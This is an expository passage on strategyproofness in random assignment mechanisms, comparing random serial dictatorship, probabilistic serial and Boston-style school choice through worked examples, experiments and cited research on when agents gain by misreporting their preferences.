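These properties are also sufficient. Let g be any increasing function with diminishing increments that is 0 for the empty set and 1 for the set of all objects, and let the agent's chance of getting each object be the amount that the object adds to g when it joins the objects ranked above it. Let T be the agent's true top k objects. An honest report gives a chance of g(T) of getting one of them. After a lie, the chance of getting each object x in T is the amount that x adds to the objects above it in the false ranking. If we remove the objects outside T from that set, x adds at least as much as before, because increments diminish. These new amounts add up to g(T),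 so no lie can raise the chance of getting one of the true top k objects, for any k.

Under RSD, g(S) has a simple meaning: it is the chance that at least one object in S is still available when the agent's turn comes. In the running profile, agent 1 finds all three objects with probability 1/3, only a and c with probability 1/3, only a with probability 1/6 and only c with probability 1/6. This gives the following values:

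| Set S | {a} | {b} | {c} | {a, b} | {a, c} | {b, c} | {a, b, c} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g(S) | 5/6 | 1/3 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1 | 5/6 | 1 |

The object b alone gives the agent a 1/3 chance, but it adds nothing to the chance from {a}, because a is available whenever b is. Under RSD, the gain from adding an object y to a set S always diminishes as S grows, because y helps only when nothing in S is left, which becomes rarer.

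The earlier mechanism gives a single agent their first choice of three objects with probability p and their second choice otherwise, so g is p for each single object and 1 for each pair. When p is between 1/2 and 2/3, honesty is optimal only before the draw. For these values of p, and no others, g has diminishing increments but no random menu contains something from S with probability g(S) for every S.

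The function g is a polymatroid rank function. *Random Assignment of Indivisible Goods under Constraints* (2022) uses a known fact about a closely related set of lotteries. Applied here, it implies that among all lotteries that give each set S a chance of at most g(S), one stochastically dominates the rest. This lottery gives the agent the highest possible chance of their favourite object, then the highest possible chance of their second choice, and so on. A strategyproof mechanism in effect offers the agent all these lotteries, and honest reporting gets them the best one.

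### A stronger condition on whole matchings

Strategyproofness limits how an agent's chances may change, but each of those chances is the sum of the probabilities of many matchings. Basteck's *probabilistic monotonicity* applies the same idea to each matching separately. It requires that a matching's probability not fall when preferences change, as long as no agent starts to prefer another object to the one that the matching assigns them.

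Probabilistic monotonicity also needs checking only for adjacent swaps. When an agent raises y above x, every matching that gives them y must become at least as likely as before, and every matching that gives them neither x nor y must keep the same probability. Adding up the probabilities of the matchings that give the agent each object yields the three axioms of Mennle and Seuken, so the condition implies strategyproofness.

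Basteck uses Gibbard's lemma to show that the two conditions are equivalent in voting when no voter is indifferent between any two alternatives. They are not equivalent in assignment, because an agent is indifferent between all the matchings that give them the same object, and their report can shift probability among those matchings without affecting their own chances of getting each object.

Basteck gives an example with three agents. Agent 1 takes their favourite object. Agent 2 chooses next if agent 1 ranks the other two objects in alphabetical order, and otherwise agent 3 does. Nobody can gain by lying, since agent 1 gets their favourite either way and the other two can't affect the order. Suppose everyone ranks a > b > c, so that agents 1, 2 and 3 get a, b and c respectively. If agent 1 reports a > c > b instead, agents 2 and 3 swap objects. The probability of the original matching drops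 from 1 to 0, even though it still gives agent 1 their favourite and the other two haven't changed their rankings.

RSD satisfies probabilistic monotonicity, and Basteck proves that no other ex-post efficient mechanism with equal treatment of equals does. But whether RSD satisfies it depends on how the organisers run the draw. Suppose again that everyone ranks a > b > c. RSD gives each agent a one-third chance of each object, and organisers working from that table could pick abc, bca or cab with equal probability. If agent 1 now reports a > c > b, the only lottery that produces the new RSD table gives abc a probability of 1/6, down from 1/3, although agent 1 still ranks a first. With a random order of agents, the probability would have been 1/6 both times.

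## Short lists, several objects and other conditions that can break the guarantee

RSD can stop being strategyproof even when the organisers draw the order fairly and without using the reports. The proof assumes that agents can submit their whole ranking, that each receives one object, and that nobody cares what the others get. Real allocations often violate at least one of these assumptions.

### Lists with a maximum length

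Suppose three agents all rank a > b > c, but each can list only one object. The agents take turns in random order, and each gets the object they listed if it is still available and nothing otherwise. Getting nothing has utility 0. If the other two list a, an agent who also lists a gets it with probability 1/3, for an expected utility of u(a)/3. An agent who lists b gets it for certain, which is better whenever u(b) > u(a)/3. If the other two list b, listing a is best because the agent gets it for certain. An agent with u(b) > u(a)/3 therefore has no dominant strategy, because the best choice depends on what the others list.

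Without a cap, an agent always gets their favourite among the objects left at their turn. Here, an agent who listed a and finds it gone gets nothing, although b and c are still available. If this agent alone could submit a full ranking, while the other two list only a, the agent would get a with probability 1/3 and b with probability 2/3, which is better than getting b for certain. The cap would do no harm if the agents chose in person, one after another, because each would see what was left before naming an object.

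In *Constrained School Choice*, Haeringer and Klijn (2008) study caps on list length under deferred acceptance and top trading cycles. RSD is the special case of deferred acceptance in which every school uses the same randomly drawn priority order. Haeringer and Klijn find that a cap generally leaves students without a dominant strategy, but that students should still list their chosen schools in true order, so they need to be strategic only about which schools to list. A student whose complete true ranking is exactly the submitted list can't gain by reordering it, because the uncapped mechanism is strategyproof. A student who had to leave schools off can't gain either, because they rank the listed schools in the same order.

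The cap is harmless for students whose acceptable schools all fit on the form. According to *Causal Effects in Matching Mechanisms with Strategically Reported Preferences* (2023), charging students for each school they list also breaks strategyproofness. Students then have a reason to leave out schools that are unlikely to admit them.

Such caps are common. *Credibility in school choice* (2026) gives limits of 20 programmes for Chicago high schools, six schools in London and 30 choices for college admissions in Beijing in 2025. When New York allowed 12 programmes out of about 500, roughly a quarter of students listed all 12, which suggests that the limit affected many of them. In 2009 Chicago abandoned an assignment mechanism midway through the admissions season because it was open to manipulation. *School Admissions Reform in Chicago and England* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2013) reports that the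 city then asked thousands of applicants to rank schools again under a serial dictatorship with a cap, which was also manipulable.

How much a cap matters depends on what agents know. Suppose the organisers publish the order before collecting the lists, and all agents know each other's rankings. In the three-agent example, the first agent lists a, the second b and the third c, just as if there were no cap. Haeringer and Klijn's results imply that, in every serial dictatorship, if no agent could gain by changing their list, given the others' lists, the outcome is the one that honest full lists would have produced.

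Students who know the order but not the rankings have a harder problem. *Constrained School Choice with Incomplete Information* (2021) solves it by starting with the student who chooses first, finding their best list, and working out the probability of every combination of remaining seats before moving on to the next student. Students need the probabilities of these combinations, not just each school's chance of being full, because two schools may tend to fill up together, which makes one a poor backup for the other.

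Students near the front of the order don't need to strategize. If every school has q seats and lists have k lines, a student with fewer than q × k others ahead of them can safely list their true top k schools, because those schools can't all be full yet. In an example from *Comparing School Choice and College Admission Mechanisms* (2020), the share of students protected in this way is q × k/n, where n is the number of students. With three students, one seat per school and one line per list, the share is one third. Under RSD, though, students who submit their lists before the draw don't know whether they will be protected.

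In a paper also titled *Constrained School Choice*, Calsamiglia, Haeringer and Klijn (2009) tested the effect of a cap on list length in an experiment with 864 university students in Spain. Each session had 36 participants and 36 seats at seven schools, and participants earned more money for a seat at a school they preferred more. Everyone was guaranteed a seat at their district school if they applied there, and a random draw after the lists were submitted set the other priorities. Some sessions allowed participants to list all seven schools and others only three. Anyone left without a seat earned only a small participation fee.

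Under deferred acceptance and top trading cycles, between 57 and 74 percent of participants ranked truthfully down to their district school when they could list every school. When the list was capped, 18 to 25 percent did. Most of the change came from participants listing their district school as a safe option. Among those whose district school was not in their true top three, 86 to 91 percent put it on the short list, while 9 to 18 percent put it in the first three places of a full list. Average earnings under the two mechanisms were 5 to 8 percent lower with the cap.

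Participants generally followed the advice to keep the schools they listed in true order. Under deferred acceptance, in sessions where participants tended to want the same schools, 96 percent did so with the cap and 74 percent without it. Calsamiglia and colleagues think the risk of getting nothing made people think harder, though a list of three also leaves less room for mistakes.

### Outside options and second rounds

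Some agents would rather have nothing than certain objects. This doesn't weaken the guarantee if they can rank "nothing" in its true place, because "nothing" then works like an object with room for everyone.

The guarantee also holds when agents can't rank "nothing" on the form but can refuse the object they get. Every object below an agent's outside option is then worth the same to them as the outside option. This shrinks some of the gaps between neighbouring utilities to zero but makes none negative, so lying still can't help them. Refusals may, however, leave objects unused.

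The argument assumes that the outside option is worth the same whatever the agent reports and whatever the others do. A second round can break this assumption. Suppose the organisers in the one-line example let the two agents who got nothing draw lots for b and c. If all three list a, each has a one-third chance of each object. An agent who lists b instead still gets b for certain, and gains whenever u(b) is above the average of u(a) and u(c). With the second round added, the capped RSD becomes the Boston mechanism.

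Agents may also have to give something up to take part. Suppose a tenant in flat b ranks a > b > c and must hand it back to enter a draw. Even if honest ranking is optimal after entering, the tenant may do better to stay out. The organisers can solve this by letting tenants keep their old flat as a fallback, so entering can't make them worse off.

If agents have an outside option and a strategyproof mechanism never gives anyone an unacceptable object, an agent who accepts only the objects in a set S gets something with probability g(S), the function from which all the agent's chances can be calculated. In *Strategy-proof allocation with outside option*, Zhang (2021) uses the same idea to show that two such mechanisms are equally good for every agent if they always give each agent the same chance of receiving something. The proof requires that agents can rank the outside option anywhere and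 are never indifferent between it and an object.

### Several objects each

Now suppose two agents share four objects and value a pair at the sum of its parts. Agent 1 ranks a > b > c > d and agent 2 ranks b > c > a > d. A coin toss decides who starts, and they then alternate, taking one object at a time. Agent 2 is honest, and agent 1 considers putting b first:

| Who starts | Agent 1 reports a > b > c > d | Agent 1 reports b > a > c > d |
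|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | a and c | a and b |
| Agent 2 | a and d | a and d |

If agent 1 starts and takes a, agent 2 takes b. If agent 1 instead uses the false report and takes b first, agent 2 takes c, and a is still there in the next round. When agent 2 starts, b is gone before agent 1 has a turn, so the false report changes nothing. The false report is therefore better for every utility function consistent with agent 1's ranking.

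Agent 1 loses by being honest because it uses its first pick on a, which nobody else wants yet. The organisers can prevent this by letting each agent take both objects in a single turn. No one else can then take b after agent 1 takes a. Agent 1 gets a and b when it goes first and a and d otherwise, the same as by lying in the alternating draft.

In *Manipulating picking sequences*, Bouveret and Lang state the general rule that a picking order is strategyproof only if each agent makes all their picks consecutively. If a rival picks in between, that rival might want the agent's second choice while no one else wants the first, as in the example. They also show that when an agent faces a single rival and knows the rival's ranking and the picking order, the best set the agent can obtain depends only on how the agent ranks the objects, not on how strong the agent's preferences are.

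If a new coin toss decides who picks first in each round, lying becomes risky but can still help. Tominaga, Todo and Yokoo (2016) study this version in *Manipulations in Two-Agent Sequential Allocation with Random Sequences*, using the same pair of rankings. Suppose agent 1 wins the first toss. Taking a leads to a and c or to a and d, with equal probability. Lying by taking b leads to a and b if agent 1 also wins the second toss, and to b and d otherwise. The lie helps when u(b) is above the average of u(a) and u(c). Tominaga and colleagues prove that a computer can quickly find the best strategy against one honest rival, so the extra randomness doesn't make useful lies hard to find.

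Finding the best lie is computationally hard in general when an agent has many rivals. Xiao and Ling (2019) prove in *Algorithms for Manipulating Sequential Allocation* that when the picking order is fixed, an honest agent always gets at least half the utility that the best lie would bring.

Harvard Business School has used a draft since the mid-1990s to allocate about 9,000 course seats to some 900 students a year. Students submit rankings, and a computer picks one course at a time for each of them. It draws the order at random and reverses it in every round. In *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, Budish and Cantillon (2010) show that the reversal doesn't make students honest. Suppose three students need two courses each, and each of four courses has two seats:

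- Student 1: a > b > c > d
- Student 2: b > a > c > d
- Student 3: a > c > d > b

If all three are honest, students 1 and 3 fill course a in the first round, and student 2 gets b and c. If student 2 instead ranks a first, they get a unless the draw puts them last, and b still has a seat left in the second round. Student 2 then ends up with a and b with probability 2/3, and with b and c otherwise. Students 1 and 3 are worse off because they may now miss a.

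Students don't need much information to lie in this way. Budish and Cantillon prove that when no single student can affect when courses fill up, a student who will receive k courses never loses by taking their k favourites and moving any that never fill up to the bottom of that group.

The school had surveyed students about their preferences, and Budish and Cantillon argue that the answers were truthful. They compared these answers with the rankings that students submitted for the 2005–06 draft. They then simulated both the same draft with honest students and a version of RSD in which each student takes all ten courses in one turn. The best possible average rank for ten courses is 5.5.

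| | Students who get their favourite course | Average rank of courses received |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, honest reports | 83% | 7.76 |
| Draft, actual reports | 60% | 8.35 |
| RSD, whole schedule in one turn | 47% | 8.94 |

Lying did real damage, but the strategyproof mechanism, RSD, did worse on both measures. Budish and Cantillon attribute this to what they call callousness. Under RSD, a student with a good draw takes their tenth choice before an unlucky student has taken their first. Similarly, in the four-object example, a one-turn rule lets agent 1 take b as a second choice although it is agent 2's favourite. Agent 2 then gets b only half the time, but always gets it in the draft with honest play.

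Budish and Cantillon (2011) later designed a compromise, which they analyse in the *Web Appendix for "The Multi-unit Assignment Problem"*. Students report their true rankings, and a computer uses the drawn order to manipulate the draft on their behalf. Students then have no reason to lie if the market is so large that one student's report doesn't affect when courses fill up.

*Assigning Course Schedules* (Bichler, Merting and Uzunoglu, 2018) cites results that serial dictatorships are the only strategyproof and efficient mechanisms when agents receive several objects. An organiser who accepts some inefficiency can limit how many objects each agent takes. *Constrained Serial Dictatorships can be Fair* (2023) studies serial dictatorships with such quotas, which remain strategyproof because each agent still has only one turn. With four objects, for example, the first agent could take one and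 the second the other three.

A single turn isn't enough when objects are worth more together than apart, because a ranking of single objects can't express this. At the Technical University of Munich, students need tutorials that don't overlap and preferably follow one another. Bichler and colleagues describe a version of RSD in which students rank whole schedules. This version is truthful because each schedule works like a single object, but ranking every schedule takes a lot of work. In summer 2017 there were 67 tutorial groups for four courses. If these had been spread evenly across the courses, a student could have combined them in nearly 79,000 ways, including combinations that clash. So the university asked students about preferred days, times and breaks, and used software to propose a ranking that they could adjust.

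### Caring about who gets what

Suppose rooms a, b and c lie along a corridor in that order. Agents 1 and 3 rank the rooms a > b > c, and agent 2 ranks them c > b > a. Agent 1 also gets extra utility h from living next door to agent 2.

Under RSD, agent 2 always gets c. If agent 1 reports honestly, they get a when they choose before agent 3 and b otherwise, so they live next to agent 2 half the time. If agent 1 reports b > a > c, they always get b and always live next to agent 2. Agent 1 gains by lying when h is greater than u(a) − u(b).

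The proof fails at the step that groups matchings by agent 1's room, because a matching in which agent 1 gets a is worth u(a) + h if agent 2 is in b but only u(a) if agent 2 is in c. An agent who chooses early also can't identify their favourite remaining room without predicting where others will go.

Agent 1 can't fix this by treating b as their true favourite. If agent 2 had reported b > a > c, agent 1 could often have had both room a and agent 2 next door. Working through the six orders shows that putting b first would then benefit agent 1 only if h were more than twice u(a) − u(b). If h is between one and two times that difference, agent 1's better report depends on what agent 2 reports.

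The organisers could let the two friends enter as one agent who ranks pairs of rooms. That restores truthfulness if the friends agree on a ranking, but it changes everyone else's chances.

Constraints that link agents' assignments need not break strategyproofness if each agent cares only about their own object. For instance, a college might require that two noisy students be kept apart. *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms* (2020) shows that a serial dictatorship remains truthful under any such constraint if each agent picks their favourite object among those that still allow a permitted matching. The objects available to an agent depend only on earlier choices, so the agent can't gain by misreporting.

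### Indifference and ties

Agents who value two objects equally can rank them in either order. Under a strategyproof mechanism, both orders give them the same expected utility, and no other report gives them more. The organisers can also break ties themselves, alphabetically or by a coin toss, if the method doesn't depend on the rankings.

But the matching can be inefficient. Suppose agent 1 is indifferent between objects a and b, while agent 2 prefers a. If agent 1 chooses first and breaks the tie by a coin toss, agent 1 takes object a with probability 1/2, leaving b for agent 2. Giving a to agent 2 instead would make agent 2 better off and agent 1 no worse off. Since agent 1 chooses first half the time, RSD produces an inefficient matching with probability 1/4.

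The organisers can avoid this by accepting ties and postponing the choice. They promise each agent in turn an object from the agent's highest-ranked group of equally good objects that still lets them keep every earlier promise. They decide who gets which object only at the end. In the example, they promise agent 1 "a or b", then promise agent 2 a, and agent 1 receives b. Gibbard's dictator and prime henchman work in the same way. Honesty remains optimal, because the earlier promises don't depend on the agent's report and an honest agent gets the best that those promises allow. The final matching is Pareto efficient.

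Tie-breaking does harm incentives if it penalises people for reporting ties. Suppose the organisers move anyone who reports a tie to the end of the random order, assuming that they mind less. Agent 1 is indifferent between a and b but likes c least, and two others rank a > b > c. Agent 1 always gets c if they report the tie, but only a third of the time if they claim to prefer a to b.

In a draft, an agent who picks honestly can still do worse by breaking a tie the wrong way. Suppose agent 1 picks first from the same four objects and likes a and b equally, while agent 2 ranks them b > c > a > d. If agent 1 takes a first, they end up with a and c, but if they take b first, they get both a and b. Bouveret and Lang show that an agent facing one rival should always break ties in favour of the object the rival wants more.

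## The probabilistic serial mechanism and weaker forms of strategyproofness

Bogomolnaia and Moulin deliberately gave up strategyproofness when they designed the probabilistic serial mechanism (PS), whereas capped lists and drafts lose it as a side effect of practical choices. If everyone reports honestly, PS wastes less than RSD, and no agent prefers another agent's assignment probabilities to their own. Whether these benefits justify losing strategyproofness depends on how often agents can gain by misreporting, which agents can do so, and how much they gain.

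### Eating step by step

In the running profile, agent 1 ranks a > b > c, agent 2 ranks b > a > c and agent 3 ranks b > c > a. All three eat at the same speed for one unit of time:

| Time | Agent 1 eats | Agent 2 eats | Agent 3 eats | Runs out at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | a | b | b | b |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | a | a | c | a |
| 3/4 to 1 | c | c | c | c |

Agent 1 gets a, b and c with probabilities (3/4, 0, 1/4), agent 2 with (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), and agent 3 with (0, 1/2, 1/2).

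If agent 1 reports b > a > c instead, all three start on b:

| Time | Agent 1 eats | Agent 2 eats | Agent 3 eats | Runs out at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | b | b | b | b |
| 1/3 to 5/6 | a | a | c | a |
| 5/6 to 1 | c | c | c | c |

Agents 1 and 2 now each get (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and agent 3 gets (0, 1/3, 2/3). The lie works because nobody else starts on a, so agent 1 can take some of b first and still find most of a left. Agent 1 loses a quarter of a and gains a third of b, which leaves less time for c. This change in the chance of c violates lower invariance.

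In the earlier comparison, neither lottery dominates the other. If u(c) = 0, lying raises the agent's expected utility when u(b) is more than three quarters of u(a). If u(a) is also 1, the gain is less than 1/12.

PS and RSD can create different incentives even when they produce the same random assignment. Hosseini, Larson and Cohen (2018), in *Random Serial Dictatorship versus Probabilistic Serial Rule*, give a profile in which agents 1 and 3 rank b > c > a and agent 2 ranks c > a > b. If everyone reports truthfully, agent 1 gets b with probability 1/2, c with 1/6 and a with 1/3 under both mechanisms. Under PS, agent 1 can report c > b > a and get b with probability 1/4, c with 1/2 and a with 1/4. With utilities of 10, 9 and 0 for b, c and a, this raises agent 1's expected utility from 6.5 to 7. The same false report lowers agent 1's expected utility under RSD.

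Opportunities to manipulate PS are common when there is one copy of each object. Hosseini and colleagues drew 1,000 random profiles for each combination of numbers of agents and objects. PS was manipulable in almost every profile with more than five of each, though it is fully strategyproof when there are only two objects. Their count includes any profile in which even one agent could gain, however slightly, under some utility function consistent with its preferences, so it is little evidence of how many people would actually lie.

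### Who can still rely on honesty

The weakest guarantee in use is *weak strategyproofness*, which requires that no lie lead to a different lottery that stochastically dominates the honest one. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that PS has this property when there are as many agents as objects. Weak strategyproofness means that for each lie and each set of reports by the others, the lie does not raise expected utility under some utility function consistent with the agent's true ranking. That function can differ from case to case, so for every utility function there may be some situation in which lying helps.

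Ivan Balbuzanov proposed a stronger requirement, *convex strategyproofness*, which PS also satisfies. For each agent and each ranking, there must be at least one utility function consistent with that ranking for which honesty is optimal whatever the others report. Mennle and Seuken give an example that shows how weak this requirement can be. Their mechanism has a single agent, who gets a, b and c with chances (0, 1/2, 1/2) after ranking b above c, and (1/4, 0, 3/4) after ranking c above b. Suppose the agent's true ranking is a > b > c and c is worth zero. If a is worth less than twice as much as b, the agent should be honest. If a is worth more than that, the agent should rank c above b to get a chance of a.

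*Lexicographic strategyproofness* requires truthful reporting to be optimal for agents who care most about their chance of getting their favourite and consider lower choices only to break ties. Mennle and Seuken credit Cho with proving that the probabilistic serial mechanism satisfies this condition.

The argument is short when there are at least as many agents as objects. Let T be the first moment at which an agent would eat a different object if they lied than if they were honest. At T, the honest agent starts eating x, their best remaining object, while the liar eats something else and comes to x later or not at all. Everything the agent truly prefers to x has already run out, so their chances of getting those objects are the same either way.

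The liar gets less of x. Eating other objects first makes those objects run out sooner, which can only send rivals to x sooner. When x would have run out under honest reporting, at most the amount the liar missed during the delay is left, and any rivals eating x share it. If no rival is eating x, the honest agent must have eaten it alone from the start until time 1, so the liar has no time left to catch up. The first probability that changes is therefore lower, and a lexicographic agent never gains by lying.

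The last step fails when there are more objects than agents, because everyone then eats for longer than one unit of time. The two agents from the alternating draft rank a > b > c > d and b > c > a > d. Under PS, an honest agent 1 eats all of a, then half of c and half of d. If agent 1 puts b first, they eat half of b, then all of a, which agent 2 hasn't touched, and then half of d. The lie replaces half of c with half of b and changes nothing else, so PS isn't even weakly strategyproof here. Hosseini and colleagues, who use this example, found that the share of profiles with such a dominating lie approaches one as the number of objects grows relative to the number of agents.

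### How different the utilities must be

Few people are truly lexicographic, so a participant needs to know how strong a preference is strong enough. Mennle and Seuken answer this with *partial strategyproofness*. For a number r between 0 and 1, a mechanism is r-partially strategyproof if honesty is a dominant strategy for every agent whose utilities satisfy

u(y) − u(worst) ≤ r · [u(x) − u(worst)]

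whenever the agent prefers x to y. If the worst object is worth zero, each object must be worth at most r times as much as the next better one. At r = 1 the condition excludes nobody, and the property is full strategyproofness. The largest r for which a mechanism qualifies is its *degree of strategyproofness*.

Mennle and Seuken prove that the degree is above zero exactly when a mechanism satisfies swap monotonicity and upper invariance. Under those two axioms, if a lie changes an agent's lottery, then the first object in the agent's true ranking whose chance changes becomes less likely. Let δ be the smallest nonzero change that any report can make to any chance. Suppose x is the first object whose chance falls, y is the next object down, and the worst object is worth zero. The agent gains most from lying if honesty gives x with probability only δ and the worst object otherwise, while lying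 gives y for certain. Even then, the agent gains only if u(y) is greater than δ · u(x), so honesty is optimal for every agent who meets the condition with r = δ.

If either axiom fails, some agent can misreport so that the first probability to change, going down their true ranking, increases. This misreport benefits any agent with that ranking whose utilities fall steeply enough from one object to the next, so no positive r works. Therefore, for fixed numbers of agents and objects, a mechanism has a positive degree of strategyproofness if and only if it is lexicographically strategyproof.

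The bound δ is crude. In the running profile, the lie changes agent 1's chance of c by 1/12, so δ for PS is at most 1/12. The exact degree comes from a version of the dominance test in which the chance of the k-th choice has weight rᵏ. For each K, the weighted sum over the top K choices must be at least as large after the truth as after the lie. Agent 1's lie gives these inequalities:

- K = 1: r · 3/4 ≥ r · 1/2, which always holds.
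- K = 2: r · 3/4 ≥ r · 1/2 + r² · 1/3, which holds when r ≤ 3/4.
- K = 3: r · 3/4 + r³ · 1/4 ≥ r · 1/2 + r² · 1/3 + r³ · 1/6, which always holds.

Because the test is finite, Mennle and Seuken could run it by computer on every profile. With three agents and three objects, the degree of PS is exactly 3/4, so no profile is worse than this one.

With four agents and four objects, the degree of strategyproofness drops to 1/2. Suppose agent 1 ranks a > b > c > d and the others rank b > c > d > a, c > a > b > d and c > b > d > a. If agent 1 reports truthfully, it gets a with probability 3/4 and d with probability 1/4. If it puts b first, it gets a and b with probability 1/2 each. If d is worth nothing, agent 1 gains from the lie whenever b is worth more than half as much as a.

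In both cases, the condition identifies exactly the people for whom honesty is dominant under PS. With five agents and five objects, the degree is again 1/2, but honesty is also dominant for someone with utilities of 7.99, 4, 2, 1 and 0, who narrowly misses the condition. So for a particular mechanism, the condition set by the degree can exclude some people for whom honesty is dominant.

However, a designer who knows only the degree can't guarantee that honesty is optimal for any other utilities. For any utility function that violates the condition for a given r, Mennle and Seuken construct an r-partially strategyproof mechanism under which an agent with those utilities gains by lying. For r = 1/2 and three objects, their construction can give one agent an equal chance of every object if they report a above b, and chances of (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) for a, b and c if they report b > a > c. An agent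 with utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 for a, b and c expects 0.53 from reporting honestly and 0.57 from lying. With utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, both reports give 0.5.

Agents who fall outside the condition may gain by lying, but not by much if the degree of strategyproofness is close to one. If every agent's utilities are scaled to run from 0 to 1, then for any ε > 0 there is an r below 1 such that no agent can gain more than ε by lying under an r-partially strategyproof mechanism. Mennle and Seuken suggest telling participants that they should be honest if they clearly prefer each object to the next, and that otherwise they can expect at most a small gain from lying. This advice is less simple than "always tell the truth", and it requires participants to judge the strength of their own preferences.

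### Two versions of the Boston mechanism

Under the classical Boston mechanism, students apply to their k-th choice in round k even if it is already full. Under the adaptive version, which is more common in Europe, they apply in each round to their favorite school that still has seats. This change raises the degree of strategyproofness from zero to a positive number.

Suppose four students compete for four seats, a, b, c and d, and one random order settles all ties. Student 1 ranks a > c > b > d, students 2 and 3 rank a first and b second, and student 4 ranks c first. Under the classical mechanism, an honest student 1 gets a with probability 1/3. If student 1 loses a, they apply next to c, which student 4 has already taken. The other student who lost a takes b, and student 1 is left with d. If student 1 lists b second instead, the chance of a is still 1/3, and the chance of b rises from 0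 to 1/3. This lottery dominates the honest one, so the lie benefits student 1 whatever utilities underlie the ranking. Under the adaptive mechanism, an honest student 1 skips c automatically and gets this better lottery without lying.

With three students and three seats, the two versions always give the same result. With four or more students and schools, and as many seats as students, the classical mechanism has a degree of zero. The adaptive mechanism has a positive degree whenever any single order of the students might be used to break ties. An earlier criterion by Pathak and Sönmez, which compares mechanisms by when they can be manipulated, doesn't distinguish the two versions.

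The adaptive mechanism still scores lower than PS:

| Mechanism | Degree with 3 objects, 3 agents | Degree with 4 objects, 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| RSD | 1 | 1 |
| PS | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Adaptive Boston | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Classical Boston | 1/2 | 0 |

The figures for the adaptive version come from the case where everyone ranks the schools in the same order. An honest student then has an equal chance of each of the m schools, while a student who puts the second choice first gets it for certain. When the lower choices are worth almost nothing, lying is better if the second choice is worth more than 1/(m − 1) of the first. Adding seats at each school doesn't reduce this incentive if the number of students grows in proportion, because the chances stay the same. Mennle and Seuken compute a degree of 1/2 for three objects with three, six and nine agents.

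Deferred acceptance has the best incentives, followed by the adaptive Boston mechanism and then the classical Boston mechanism. Ranking them by student welfare, measured by the submitted preferences, reverses this order.

A designer can also mix RSD and PS. *Hybrid Mechanisms* (Mennle and Seuken, 2013) studies a mixture that uses PS with probability β and RSD otherwise. In the running profile, with u(c) = 0, agent 1 gains from the usual lie under this mixture only if u(b) exceeds (1 − β/4)u(a), which is 0.9u(a) at β = 0.4. The designer can set a minimum degree of strategyproofness and then choose the largest β that meets it.

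Mixing RSD with PS works because whenever an adjacent swap changes an agent's chances under PS, it also changes them under RSD, so RSD penalises every swap that PS might reward. The method doesn't work for every pair of mechanisms. Mixing RSD with the classical Boston mechanism can reduce the degree of strategyproofness to zero, however small the weight on Boston.

### Honest on average

The guarantees so far must hold for every possible set of reports. *Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility* instead averages the agent's chances over their beliefs about the others' reports. It requires the average lottery from reporting truthfully to stochastically dominate the average lottery from any misreport.

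Dasgupta and Mishra show that PS meets this requirement if each agent believes that the others' rankings are independent and that every ranking is equally likely. With three agents and three objects, averaging over the 36 pairs of reports the other two could make gives an agent their reported first choice with probability 142/216, their second with 51/216 and their third with 23/216. Agent 1 has a 66 percent chance of a and a 24 percent chance of b by telling the truth, and swapping a and b in the report reverses these chances. The lie that helped in the running profile is therefore a bad idea for someone who knows nothing about the other agents' preferences.

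The general proof uses the same idea. PS and the beliefs both treat all objects alike, so an agent's average chance of an object depends only on where they rank it. Raising an object one place never lowers its chance under PS, so the average chances can't increase down the list. A lie only rearranges these chances among the objects, and a truthful report gives the best object the largest chance. The result covers any mechanism that treats objects alike and never lowers the chance of an object that an agent raises, including versions of PS in which some agents eat faster than others.

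It depends heavily on the beliefs being exactly uniform. Let p(R) be the probability that a rival has ranking R, independently and with the same probabilities for both rivals. For an agent who ranks a > b > c, the average chance of c after an honest report exceeds the average chance after the lie b > a > c by

1/6 · [p(a > b > c) + p(b > a > c)] · [p(b > c > a) − p(a > c > b)].

If rivals are even slightly more likely to rank b > c > a than a > c > b, the lie makes the worst object, c, less likely, so truthful reporting no longer dominates. The violation is tiny near the uniform belief. If the first ranking is one percentage point more likely than under uniform beliefs and the second one point less likely, the lie reduces the probability of c by about a tenth of a percentage point and moves about 42 points of probability from a to b. The agent gains from it only if the utility gap between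 a and b is less than about 0.3 percent of the gap between b and c.

Dasgupta and Mishra prove that any mechanism must be fully strategyproof if it never lowers an agent's chance of an object when the agent ranks it higher, and if honesty dominates on average for every independent and identical belief within some small distance of a given one. When an agent swaps two adjacent objects, the average change in the agent's chance of any other object must be zero for all beliefs in that neighbourhood. This average is a polynomial in the probabilities of the rankings, so if it is zero throughout a neighbourhood, it is zero everywhere. The change must therefore be zero for each set of rival reports, which gives upper and lower invariance. Averaging over beliefs thus helps PS only if the designer is sure of the beliefs or willing to ignore very small gains from lying.

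### Many copies of each object

Under PS, an agent gains by lying because their own eating changes when objects run out. With many copies and many eaters, one agent hardly affects the timing. Suppose there are k copies of each object in the running profile and k agents with each of the three rankings. An honest agent of the first kind still gets (3/4, 0, 1/4). If one of them puts b first, b runs out at time k/(2k + 1), a little before 1/2. Working through the rest, the lie pays only if u(b) is more than 1 − 1/(4k) times u(a), with u(c) = 0:

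| Copies of each object | Lie pays if u(b)/u(a) is above | Cut in the risk of c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.917 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 0.975 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.9975 | 0.001 |

Someone who values b at 0.9 should lie when there are one or two copies, and should be honest from three copies on.

Kojima and Manea (2010), in *Incentives in the probabilistic serial mechanism*, prove that for fixed object types and a fixed utility function, telling the truth is a weakly dominant strategy for an agent if there are enough copies of every type, regardless of how many other agents there are and what they report. The number of copies needed depends on the utility function, so for any given number, an agent who is nearly indifferent between two objects may still gain by lying. Mennle and Seuken computed that the degree of strategyproofness of PS rises as settings grow, and Daniel Abächerli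 proved in a master's thesis that it converges to one.

Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish proposed a more general standard, *strategyproofness in the large*. In the simplified form that Mennle and Seuken use, the set of objects and a finite list of possible utility functions stay fixed while the numbers of agents and copies grow. It requires that, for every ε > 0, no agent can gain more than ε by misreporting once the market is large enough. The original version is weaker because it also lets agents be uncertain about the others' reports.

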